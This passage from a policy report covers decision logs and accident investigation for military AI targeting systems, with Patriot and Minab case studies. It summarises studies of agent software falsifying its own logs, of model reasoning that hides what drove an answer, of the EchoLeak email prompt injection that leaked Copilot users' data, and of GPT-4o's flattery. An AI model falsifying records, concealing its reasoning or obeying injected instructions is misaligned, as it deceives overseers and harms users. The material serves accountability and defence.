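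A secret key makes it harder to tamper with a hash chain undetected. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a chain in which nobody can calculate a valid hash without the key. The software detected all 500 attempts to modify, delete, reorder or forge entries. That result is mathematically expected when the attacker lacks the key, but the method offers no protection against someone who runs the server and has the key.

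Chained hashes also don't show when someone has deleted the end of a log. If an administrator deletes the last 200 entries of a 5,000-entry log, the remaining 4,800 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) recommends storing the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else. If a unit sends both to another headquarters every five minutes, anyone who later rewrites the log can change only the last five minutes of entries without being detected.

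The hardest problem is a log entry that was false or missing from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the software that runs AI agents and records what they do. They made one of these programs falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check, because nobody had changed them after the program wrote them.

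Records can also be misleading without any sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used program, left out actions the model had requested in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Most of the other programs did much better. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside copy and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A reader could not have detected the problem from those 33 records alone.

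Careful reading misses many alterations. When researchers altered records in one place, the best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations and a panel of people noticed 37%. Comparing each record with a second one kept outside the agent's software worked far better. In one test, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

For a targeting system, the second record could come from the network gateway that carries recommendations to analysts, or from the system that passes orders to weapons. If a daily comparison shows 5,000 recommendations at the gateway and 4,988 in the decision log, someone can look for the missing 12 while the staff still remember the day. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log, aims for less than a millisecond of delay per event but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. A programme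 that buys such a product still needs the second record.

### Custody and access

Like the configuration files, the log needs a copy outside the unit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an organisation keeps an append-only log of its own activity, outsiders still have to trust the organisation. After the Vincennes shootdown, tapes from some of the ship's 21 recording tracks went for analysis to a laboratory in Virginia that was separate from the ship but still part of the Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*. A military service could have its safety centre or inspector general keep the copies, with units sending them every day instead of after a disaster.

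Much of the log will be classified, and some entries may reveal an intelligence source that few people are cleared to know about. The programme can divide the log into an index of recommendation numbers, times and hashes, and a set of encrypted entries with different keys for different levels of clearance. An investigator without the highest clearance can still see that an entry exists and ask for it. The software should add a random value to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short entry and check the guess against the index.

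The system must also record who reads the log. In 2025 the US Army warned that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril was a "black box" that made it impossible to tell whether unauthorised users could access its applications and data. The Brennan Center reports that the Army has apparently mitigated the problem. A similar gap in a decision log could let an insider study the unit's targeting methods without leaving a record.

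### What aircraft and robots record

Flight data recorders are the most mature precedent. eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the US rule for airliners, lists 91 items and requires airliners built after August 2002 to record at least 88 of them. The list includes the pilot's control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces, so investigators can distinguish what the pilot asked for from what the aircraft did. It also includes whether the autopilot was engaged and which format the cockpit displays were using. A decision log similarly needs to record separately what the model recommended, what the screen showed and how the human responded.

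In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", the equivalent of a flight recorder for robots. A 2022 draft standard for it covers sensor readings, movements and decisions. It suggests recording movements every two seconds and a camera image every ten. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot.

The draft would need changes for military use. It makes recording the robot's decision optional, and even when the decision is recorded, the reason for it can be left out. It overwrites the oldest entries when storage is full. Its checksum, a short code calculated from each entry, reveals accidental damage but isn't designed to stop a forger. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a record of the robot's internal states would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible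 for a robot that follows written ethical rules, but a neural network's internal states are millions of numbers with no accompanying explanation.

The engineering association IEEE published a standard for recorders in motor vehicles in 2004 and revised it in 2021. Its transparency standard, IEEE 7001, also dates from 2021 and defines levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators. A purchaser can use those levels to specify how much an investigator must be able to find out. A more general standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft in August 2026. It sets out common requirements and an information model for recording events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. A programme would still have to decide which events matter in targeting.

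Unlike an aircraft, which has one crew, one recorder and a clear beginning and end to each flight, a targeting platform may run a detector in one data centre, a map database in another and screens at three headquarters. No single machine records the whole decision, so every server has to label its log entries about a recommendation with the same number for investigators to assemble them later. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent's log entry lacks this number and the permission server has lost its records for that hour, so nobody can tell whether the agent had permission to act.

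A crash usually cuts the power to an aircraft's recorder, which preserves the last hours of the flight, but servers running shared software keep processing new recommendations after an accident and may overwrite the old ones. Copies at several sites can protect these records, so the servers don't need armoured boxes.

Programmes also have to decide what happens when logging fails. A crew defending a ship against a missile can't wait for someone to replace a full disk, so a defensive system should keep running and raise an alarm. For planned strikes, the software could hold back new recommendations until the log works again.

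### How long to keep records, and how much space they take

Aviation also shows how easily evidence is lost when the retention period is short. US airliners have long been required to keep only the last two hours of cockpit sound. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew in San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to 100 feet before climbing away over waiting aircraft. The recorder overwrote the crew's conversation before the airline's managers learned how serious the event was. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum to 25 hours for newly built aircraft. Even 25 hours might not have been enough in San Francisco, depending on how long the aircraft operated before the notification, which came 46 hours late.

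Reports of civilian deaths can take months to reach the military, so a decision log needs a much longer retention period. Storage is not the main obstacle. The table assumes 5,000 recommendations a day, Maven's reported capacity, for 38 days, the length of the Iran campaign according to the White House.

| Record | Assumption | Each day | 38 days |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendations | 5,000 at 20 MB each | 100 GB | 3.8 TB |
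| Full video from one drone | 10 Mbit/s for 20 hours | 90 GB | 3.4 TB |
| Full video from 50 drones | 10 Mbit/s for 20 hours each | 4.5 TB | 171 TB |

Twenty megabytes holds ten seconds of video (12.5 MB), two detailed stills (6 MB), an image of the screen (1 MB) and half a megabyte of text. The records for the whole campaign fit on one large hard drive, and three copies take up 11.4 TB. Recommendations from a language model usually need less space, since 100,000 words of plain English take up about 600 kilobytes.

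Full video takes far more space than the recommendation log, at 4.5 GB per hour of flight. A programme might keep the video for 90 days and the log for several years, and keep records of anything that led to a strike indefinitely. A complaint or suspected error should automatically stop the deletion of all records from that place and day.

Deleting old entries would normally break the hash chain. The design in *aiAuthZ* avoids this by erasing an entry's encrypted contents and keeping its hash and the outcome. Investigators can still verify the chain, and they can see that the entry existed and when someone erased its contents.

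Drones pose a different problem because their recorders may not come back. A loitering munition destroys its recorder when it hits the target, and jamming can cut its link minutes earlier. Airliner recorders must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, according to PlaneFYI's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*. That much protection would be too heavy for many small drones, and an enemy might reach the recorder before friendly forces do.

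The drone can send a reduced record while the link lasts. One 200-kilobyte still every ten seconds needs 160 kbit/s, or 1.6% of the capacity that full video needs. The system should send the most important entries first, such as a new target selection. If the link is already lost, the last reliable record will be from the launch, so the launch entry has to include the target description, the search area and the latest information the operator had.

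### Replaying language models and agents

Investigators can rerun the truck detector with the saved video and settings and expect almost the same score. A language model's output is harder to reproduce. The model normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of likely ones, so the same request can produce different answers.

Turning off this random choice removes most of the variation, but some can remain. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) attributes this mainly to servers processing requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. *AgentReplay* (2026) explains that one changed token can then change the rest of the answer. Investigators can't recreate the batch unless they know how many other users were sending requests at that moment.

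Making a model's outputs repeatable is difficult partly because it can slow the system down. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which reruns with fixed settings matched more than 98% of tokens, and other work that achieved exact repetition on fixed hardware. In its own tests, code repeated exactly but the wording of prose varied. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to make only selected requests repeatable without slowing the rest. A headquarters could use such a method for requests that feed into targeting.

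When investigators can't repeat a run exactly, they can rerun the request many times and report how often the answer recurs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports this match rate instead of claiming that a run is reproducible. If a model wrongly calls a building a barracks in 30 of 100 reruns, it was prone to that error. If it never makes the error in those 100 reruns, investigators can conclude with 95% confidence that the error happens in less than about 3% of runs, but not that the original log is false.

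Agents also depend on tools and data that change. An agent that searched a target database in March will get different results if it repeats the search in June, and a weather service won't repeat last spring's forecast. The log therefore has to contain every request to a tool and the full response. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores the responses of the model and its tools and supplies them again during a replay. This reliably reconstructs what happened, but it doesn't test whether the model would make the same choice again, because the model's answers come from storage.

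Rerunning the model itself over a long task usually fails to reproduce the original sequence of steps. If an agent takes 40 steps and each has a 98% chance of matching the original, the whole sequence matches only 45% of the time. After the first difference, the agent may make a request for which the log has no stored response. Investigators can instead restore the recorded state before a particular step and rerun only that step. They might remove one document from the agent's inputs to see whether it still proposes the same target. For this, the log must contain everything the model received at each step, including earlier messages that the software shortened to save space.

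### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Experiments show that this text can omit what drove the answer, so an investigator who treats it as the explanation for a recommendation may be misled.

In the usual test, researchers add a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. It also describes a trigonometry problem with a planted answer of 4. The model appeared to calculate its way to 4, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

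Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models trained to reason are already more faithful than others, though far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. On easier questions, a model may have settled on its answer long before the text ends. *Lie to Me* (2026) also treats faithfulness as varying with the model and the task, so a good result on mathematics problems is weak evidence of faithfulness on intelligence reports.

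The log should still keep the reasoning, because it can point investigators to things worth checking. Suppose a model classifies a building as a weapons store and cites heavy lorry traffic, but its input also included an old database entry with the label "military". Investigators can delete the label and rerun the request several times. If the conclusion usually changes, the label mattered, even if the reasoning didn't mention it. The log must also record whether the vendor supplied the full reasoning or only a summary, since a summary may leave out a sentence investigators need.

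### Objections to logging

An enemy who captures a log could learn which sensors a force has, how it ranks targets and how quickly it reacts. Drones can guard against this well by encrypting each entry with a public key while the matching private key stays at headquarters, so a captured drone contains nothing that can decrypt its older entries. The central log is the bigger risk, because one successful intrusion could expose a whole campaign. Separate keys, a record of every access and prompt deletion of unneeded contents all reduce the damage, but a force that wants to investigate its mistakes has to accept some risk.

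Operators may object to the extra work. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes commanders with 90 seconds to decide on a recommendation that they can't fully audit. A 30-second form would use a third of that time and, across 5,000 recommendations a day, would take about 42 hours of work. The software should therefore fill in nearly every field. If it requires a reason, it should do so for both approvals and refusals. Requiring one only for refusals would make approval quicker, which could tempt tired operators to approve.

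Commanders may also become more cautious, or move their real discussions to unrecorded phone calls, if they expect lawyers to study every hesitation. Pilots' unions and individual commenters made a similar argument against longer cockpit recordings, fearing that crews would censor themselves, employers would misinterpret conversations and prosecutors would use the recordings. The FAA replied that its rules bar it from using the recordings for civil penalties or action against a pilot's certificate, but acknowledged that it can't control what airlines do with recordings they hold.

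A military service could make a similar promise for honest mistakes, but not for suspected crimes. The promise would be more credible if safety investigators held the log and disciplinary authorities had to apply for access. Logs can also protect commanders and operators. The entry for the bus would show that the analyst saw no warning and no score, which is a better defence than the analyst's word. Neither side in the cockpit dispute offered measurements of how recording changes behaviour, so a service that introduces decision logs should compare the number of refusals and the length of discussions before and after.

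The log also records in detail how each operator works. Supervisors could use it to rank analysts by speed, which would encourage the hurried approvals it is meant to reveal. A unit can limit the log to the recommendation and the files opened during the review, leaving out camera footage, private messages and keystrokes. It can also give supervisors figures for the whole shift and release an individual's entries only after a recheck finds an error or someone opens an inquiry. The unit can't promise that nobody will ever look at individual review times, because they are one of the few ways to find out whether anyone is checking the machine. Operators should know this before their first shift and be able to read their own entries.

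## Reconstructing a failure

Even with good logs, a technician who restarts a server, or an officer who gathers the whole shift to ask what happened, can spoil evidence before anyone has recorded it. Investigators should therefore first preserve the records and freeze the configuration, then build a timeline and list rival explanations. They can then replay the event, change one factor at a time, and report what they could not determine.

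### Preserving the evidence

After the strike on the bus at the old depot, the duty officer has to tell everyone who holds part of the record to stop deleting it. That includes the drone unit, the data centre with the map database, the network gateway and any vendor, which is the easiest to forget. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers have agreements under which the vendor stores nothing. A military contract may set different terms, but if the 30-day default applied and news of civilian deaths took five weeks to arrive, the vendor would already have deleted its copy.

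Freezing the configuration can conflict with operations, because a commander with a faulty detector wants it corrected at once. *AIR* (2026) illustrates the conflict. It measures whether a system for responding to incidents involving AI agents detects an incident, contains the damage, restores a safe state, and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Restoring a safe state and adding a rule both alter the system that investigators need to examine. The unit should therefore copy the whole system before anyone repairs it. In the bus case, it could set the analyst's workstation aside, store baseline 43, and give the analyst another machine. If an attack leaves no time for this, someone should at least write down what the technicians changed.

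Memories also change, so investigators should interview the analyst and the duty commander separately and ask what each remembers seeing before showing either of them the log. Once a witness has seen a replay, nobody can separate the witness's memory of the event from what the replay showed.

### The timeline and the rival explanations

The strike came 24 minutes after the video frame of the bus. A timeline limited to those minutes would show little more than an analyst approving a wrong label. Aviation investigators use a classification with four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, supervision, and the organisation's own decisions. Ezell and colleagues take it as one of their models. In the bus case, the conditions include the seven other alerts waiting for the analyst. Supervision includes the officer's decision on Wednesday to lower the threshold to a value nobody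 had tested. The organisation's decisions include setting a release date that left no time to test it.

The timeline should also state when the unit learned of each event. The unit learned of the new bus station, for example, the day after the strike.

Investigators should list the rival explanations before they replay anything, because people tend to stop looking once they have seen a convincing replay. For each explanation, they need a record that could rule it out as well as one that could support it.

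| Explanation | Records to check | Would support it | Would exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Dated copies of maps and target entries | The entry is older than the change on the ground | The entry was correct on the day |
| Model error | Stored model, input and settings | The input was clear, and the model still gives a wrong output | The logged output was correct |
| Faulty integration | Model output, gateway record, screen image, coordinates sent to the weapon | A value changed or disappeared between two systems | The values match at every step |
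| Wrong setting | Baseline and history of changes | The error disappears at the approved value | The setting matched the approved and tested value |
| Operator error | Screen image, files opened, review time, written procedures | The operator had the right information and enough time, and skipped a required check | The operator made every required check |
| Command pressure | Orders, quotas, staffing, waiting alerts, overturned refusals, interviews | A commander shortened the checks or penalised refusals | Orders, workload and independent interviews all show that the checks kept their normal time |

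A failure can have several causes. In the bus case, the map was out of date, the model mislabelled a bus, and the threshold was untested. Command pressure is the hardest cause to exclude, since a commander can apply it in a phone call or a passing remark. Investigators who report to that commander are also in a poor position to look for it.

### Replaying the event

The first run should reproduce the event exactly. If investigators load baseline 43 and the detector gives the bus a score of 0.71, as it did on Thursday, they can start changing things. If it gives 0.60, some part of the record is wrong or missing, and further comparisons would be unreliable until they find it.

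Going back to either detector 3.1 or the tested threshold removes the alert, and loading the April map adds a civilian-site warning, so the failure had no single cause. The officer lowered the threshold because analysts were missing trucks. Raising it again could bring that problem back, so investigators should rerun the week's video at 0.80 and count the real trucks the unit would have missed.

The run with the April map shows that a warning would have appeared, but not that the analyst would have acted on it. Investigators can't rerun the analyst's decision, but they can mix the original screen into a set of ordinary cases and show it to other trained analysts who don't know about the strike. If 12 out of 20 approve the label, the analyst made a mistake that many colleagues would also have made, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A second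 group could see the same screen with the warning added.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss causes that work together. Suppose the software warns about a site only if the map and the target database both list it as civilian, and both are out of date. Correcting either one alone changes nothing, so each error looks harmless. Something similar may have happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have contributed to the problem in combination.

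Six factors with two possible values each give 64 combinations, and a computer can often run a detector on all of them overnight. If each run is slow or expensive, investigators can test only the original setup, the six single changes and the 15 pairs of changes, which takes 22 runs. This would catch any two factors working together, but not three.

The report should then separate what the records establish from what is probable and what remains undetermined. The detector's score and the missing warning are established. It may be probable that most analysts would have refused the target with a warning. It may remain undetermined whether the commander hurried the analyst, because nobody recorded their phone call. For every undetermined point, the report should name the missing record so the programme can start keeping it.

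### When an AI agent is involved

An agent can take dozens of steps with several tools before anything goes wrong, so a failure can have many possible causes. Ezell and colleagues sort them into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as vague instructions, a broken tool or false information. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume the agent has a human-like mind.

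An agent that prepares summaries of possible targets might request the latest satellite image of a building and get an error because the image server is overloaded. If the scaffolding drops the error message, the agent might write its summary from a two-year-old image without mentioning the date. The overloaded server is a contextual factor, the lost message is a system factor, and drawing a conclusion from too little information is a cognitive error. The programme could add server capacity, correct the scaffolding or change how the agent handles missing images. If an inquiry recorded only "AI error", the programme would have no basis for choosing among these fixes.

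Ezell and colleagues match each group of causes to the records that could reveal it. The agent's responses and written reasoning can help identify causes in all three groups, although the written reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its output. The system prompt and each version's change log mainly help identify system factors. Tool versions, error codes and the state of each tool before, during and after the event help identify contextual factors. In the example, the server's error code would show that the agent had requested a new image and failed to get one.

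Ezell and colleagues separate what developers should put in an incident report from what they should keep for investigators. The report gives the exact version, the settings and a redacted log, and investigators can ask for the full log later. A military service could divide classified records the same way. In severe cases, Ezell and colleagues say, developers should let investigators examine the model itself, perhaps on the company's premises.

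EchoLeak was a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The public advisories show that Copilot's filters failed to stop the attack. They don't show whether the model misclassified the hidden text as a request from its user, or correctly classified it as outside content and followed it anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't judge the fix without knowing which happened.

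That is one case, analysed from public information, so it can't show whether two teams using the framework would reach the same conclusion about a real accident. Ezell and colleagues also say the framework may miss causes specific to one field. Command pressure is a military example.

### Safety, disciplinary, criminal and civilian-harm inquiries

A safety inquiry aims to prevent the same failure from happening again. The people who made the mistakes often know most about them, but they have good reason to keep quiet if the truth could end their careers. US military safety investigators can therefore promise witnesses confidentiality, so that commanders can't use their statements to punish them. The protection also covers the investigators' deliberations, but other inquiries can still use factual evidence such as logs, stored models or wreckage.

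A disciplinary inquiry examines whether someone broke a rule or neglected a duty, and can lead to a reprimand or dismissal. A criminal inquiry examines whether someone committed an offence. Suspects can refuse to answer, and prosecutors must be able to show who held each piece of evidence and that nobody altered it, which is much easier if the unit hashed its logs on the first day.

Civilian-harm investigators try to determine who died or was injured, whether the military's operation was responsible, and what the military owes the survivors. They need evidence from families, hospitals, journalists and commercial satellites, because drone video may show a roof but not who was under it. They also need enough staff. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Officials said the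 remaining staff couldn't investigate major incidents, including the school strike in Minab.

All of these inquiries can work from one verified copy of the records, but the safety team needs its own interviewers and files. An analyst won't believe a promise of confidentiality if the same officer runs the safety and disciplinary interviews. But if a service conducts only a safety inquiry and keeps all of it confidential, bereaved families and Congress learn almost nothing. The service can avoid this by publishing the factual timeline and keeping only the testimony confidential.

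### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot used criteria written by programmers, not machine learning, to classify a radar track as a hostile missile, so investigators could read those criteria and compare them with the aircraft's flight.

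The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. On the night of 22 March 2003, the aircraft was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A nearby Patriot battery's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen instantly.

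The classification depended on the target's flight profile and on the lack of a reply from its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers an automatic radio challenge. The criteria were broad enough for a descending jet to match because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

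The Patriot crew were fully trained, but in training they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The battery was already in action, but the crew also lacked much of their equipment, including a communications suite still on its way from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and the board thought the poor connection might have made those codes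 harder to receive. The late shipment may therefore have weakened two separate ways of identifying friendly aircraft.

The investigators had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses, but they couldn't directly establish why its IFF had not replied. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But there was no firm evidence that the equipment answered a single challenge during the mission. The investigators ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator hadn't switched it off. They then learned that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning, and judged a power failure the most likely explanation.

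That was inferred by ruling out other explanations, and it leaves open whether loading the Mode 1 codes would have helped. They would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in that mode, and a complete power failure would presumably have stopped replies in both modes. The board concluded only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the contributory factors. Both findings can be right, but an inquiry that examined only compliance would clear the crew and leave the rules unchanged for later crews.

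The Defense Science Board (2005) examined the two shootdowns and a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after the aircraft's crew mistook the battery for an enemy system. The board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said operators had been trained to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

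Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,500. Under the zero-failure rule, testers would need roughly 61,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. The comparison is rough, because not every flight passed within view of a battery, but it shows how a large test programme can miss a rare error. More trials would have added little to what the services already knew about Mode 4, however, because its weakness had appeared in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting solution.

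The board also acknowledged that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure" in the three incidents. Its full report is classified, and the public summary doesn't reconstruct the F/A-18's loss in detail. Later accounts can sound more certain than this evidence allows. Kane and Chaudhry, for instance, write that Patriot's operators learned to trust its outputs "unconditionally" and had no way to question its sensors, which is a stronger claim than the public summary makes.

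### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Kane and Chaudhry report 156 dead, including 120 children. A July statement from the Office of Senator Cortez Masto, *Cortez Masto, Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Report on U.S. Bombing* (2026), gives a total of about 175, also including 120 children.

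The evidence that US forces carried out the Minab school strike is strong, but it comes mainly from unnamed officials. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation followed. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* traces this to an early intelligence assessment that the missile was Iranian, which officials dismissed almost immediately. Trump still expressed doubt in June, saying "I don't think it was us", according to Sky News' *Senators demand Pentagon reveals outcome of Minab school strike probe* (2026).

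The strike's intended target is less clear. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report in the Oman Observer, places the school on the same block as Revolutionary Guard navy buildings. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the school was on an active Iranian missile base. Planners might have chosen the wrong building within a military site, or listed the whole site as military when part of it no longer was. The target entry and the aim point would show which of these happened.

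Most press accounts of the cause begin with the outdated target data. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. The Russian newspaper Ведомости, in *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), summarises the review's findings as outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images, and excessive trust in AI. A newsletter, Erfan (2026), blames only AI in its headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but its text also lists old intelligence, old images and staff cuts.

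Excessive trust in AI is also different from an AI error. Maven might have passed on a stale database entry unchanged, and reviewers might have assumed that the platform had checked it. Maven might have had newer information and failed to flag the contradiction. Or staff might have relied on the software to rank targets so quickly that they had no time to check any of them properly. Each would need a different remedy, and the public evidence doesn't show which, if any, happened.

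Central Command was reportedly using Maven, including Claude, on the day of the strike, but this doesn't show that Maven proposed the school or that Claude processed any information about it. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Both companies have an interest in the answer. Amodei's statement also suggests that a vendor may be unable to see how a customer uses its model on a classified network.

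The records that could settle these questions are fairly ordinary.

| Question | Record that would settle it | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| How did the school become a target? | Full history of its database entry, with observation dates | Reports of an outdated entry and an analyst's unlinked note from 2019 |
| Did Maven propose or rank it? | Maven's log of recommendations for 27 and 28 February | General accounts of Maven's use, nothing specific to the school |
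| Did Claude process information about it? | Requests and replies that mention the site, with the model version | Amodei says he doesn't know |
| What did reviewers see? | Screen images, warnings displayed and files opened | Reports that the platform contained warnings about old intelligence |
| Was newer information available? | Dated list of the satellite images each headquarters held | Reports of late updates to images |
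| Did haste weaken the checks? | Orders about the warnings, review times and staffing | Unnamed sources say commanders bypassed warnings |

If the database entry was already on a list of approved targets before Maven handled it, and Maven's log shows no change to it, that would largely rule out a model error as the origin of the mistake. The software could still have contributed by moving the site up the list, which investigators could test by rerunning the ranking with the model and data from that day. They could also give the software a recent satellite image or a public map and see whether it flags the site. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against services such as Google Maps. If such a check would have flagged the school, AI could have helped prevent the mistake, whether or not it contributed to it.

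Lawmakers have been asking for much of this information since March. According to Senator Gallego's office, senators asked what the strike was meant to hit, who authorised it and which systems the military used. Common Dreams reports that House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school and, if so, whether a person had verified it.

The formal investigation reportedly reached senior reviewers in April, but a Pentagon official still described it as "ongoing" in July. Analysts usually examine all the relevant images and intelligence straight after a notable strike, but this standard review had not begun by early July, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reported in Newsweek.

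On 10 February, 18 days before the strike, the Pentagon's inspector general issued a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven. The evaluation is classified, but a DoD Office of Inspector General document lists it. It may show whether officials already knew of a weakness relevant to Minab, or it may be unrelated to the case.

In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate reported AI failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) says their letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated map data in Minab and that a cancelled operation in the Pacific was based on false AI-generated information in an intelligence product. The letter relies on press reports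 and doesn't independently establish either failure. Inspectors general could, because they can compare classified logs with the testimony of the people involved.

### What the two cases can and can't show

In both cases, some of the most important records concern things outside the automated system. The Patriot investigators needed to know which codes the crew had loaded, where the communications equipment was and what the training covered. In Minab, if the press accounts are right, the crucial evidence is the date of an observation and a note in an unconnected tool.

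The Tornado also shows how a safeguard can fail without leaving a trace. After the accident, the senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with controllers after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. A targeting platform can apply the same principle by recording each check against the no-strike list, including those that fail or never run. Otherwise, a missing warning could mean that the site was clear or that nobody had checked it.

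An independent inquiry helped the public learn what happened to the Tornado. The crew belonged to an allied air force, which ran its own investigation, had access to American witnesses and published a summary. The families in Minab have no comparable body with access to US records. The Pentagon's silence after nine months doesn't prove concealment, since the British summary took almost 14 months to appear, but so far nobody outside the US government can check the press accounts against the evidence.

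Neither case shows how often such failures happen. Both became known because the victims were impossible to overlook, whereas a wrong strike on an isolated vehicle may never lead to an inquiry. There is also no count of the errors that operators caught, so the cases don't show whether automation made mistakes more or less common.

Neither the Patriot case nor the Minab case is a documented failure of machine learning in combat. Patriot followed written rules, and the part AI played in Minab is unknown. The two cases therefore can't show how well investigators could reconstruct a neural network's error, even with its weights and inputs on file. A service could test this without waiting for a disaster by picking a few rejected or mistaken recommendations at random each month and asking a team from outside the unit to reconstruct them from the records alone.

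## Making the requirements hold: contracts, waivers and law

Investigators need records to reconstruct a mistake, and people who are short of time mostly keep only the records they are required to keep. Guidance doesn't create that requirement. A contract can require a vendor to keep records, a department's policy can require its officials to do so unless someone with authority waives the requirement, and a statute can bind the department itself. If a programme will need model hashes or review times in two years, one of these should require that they be recorded before the system goes into use.

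### Why good guidance fails to bind

Lugo and Davis, of Purdue University, examined whether a programme office could turn the Pentagon's written advice on AI into a workable plan. They used policy scenario analysis, which applies a set of rules to an invented case to find gaps before a real programme runs into them. Their main case was a system that combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. It runs on equipment near the front, where communications are poor. For comparison, they used a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the planning phase of the software acquisition pathway and checked what 20 instructions, service rules and guides would have the office write down or decide.

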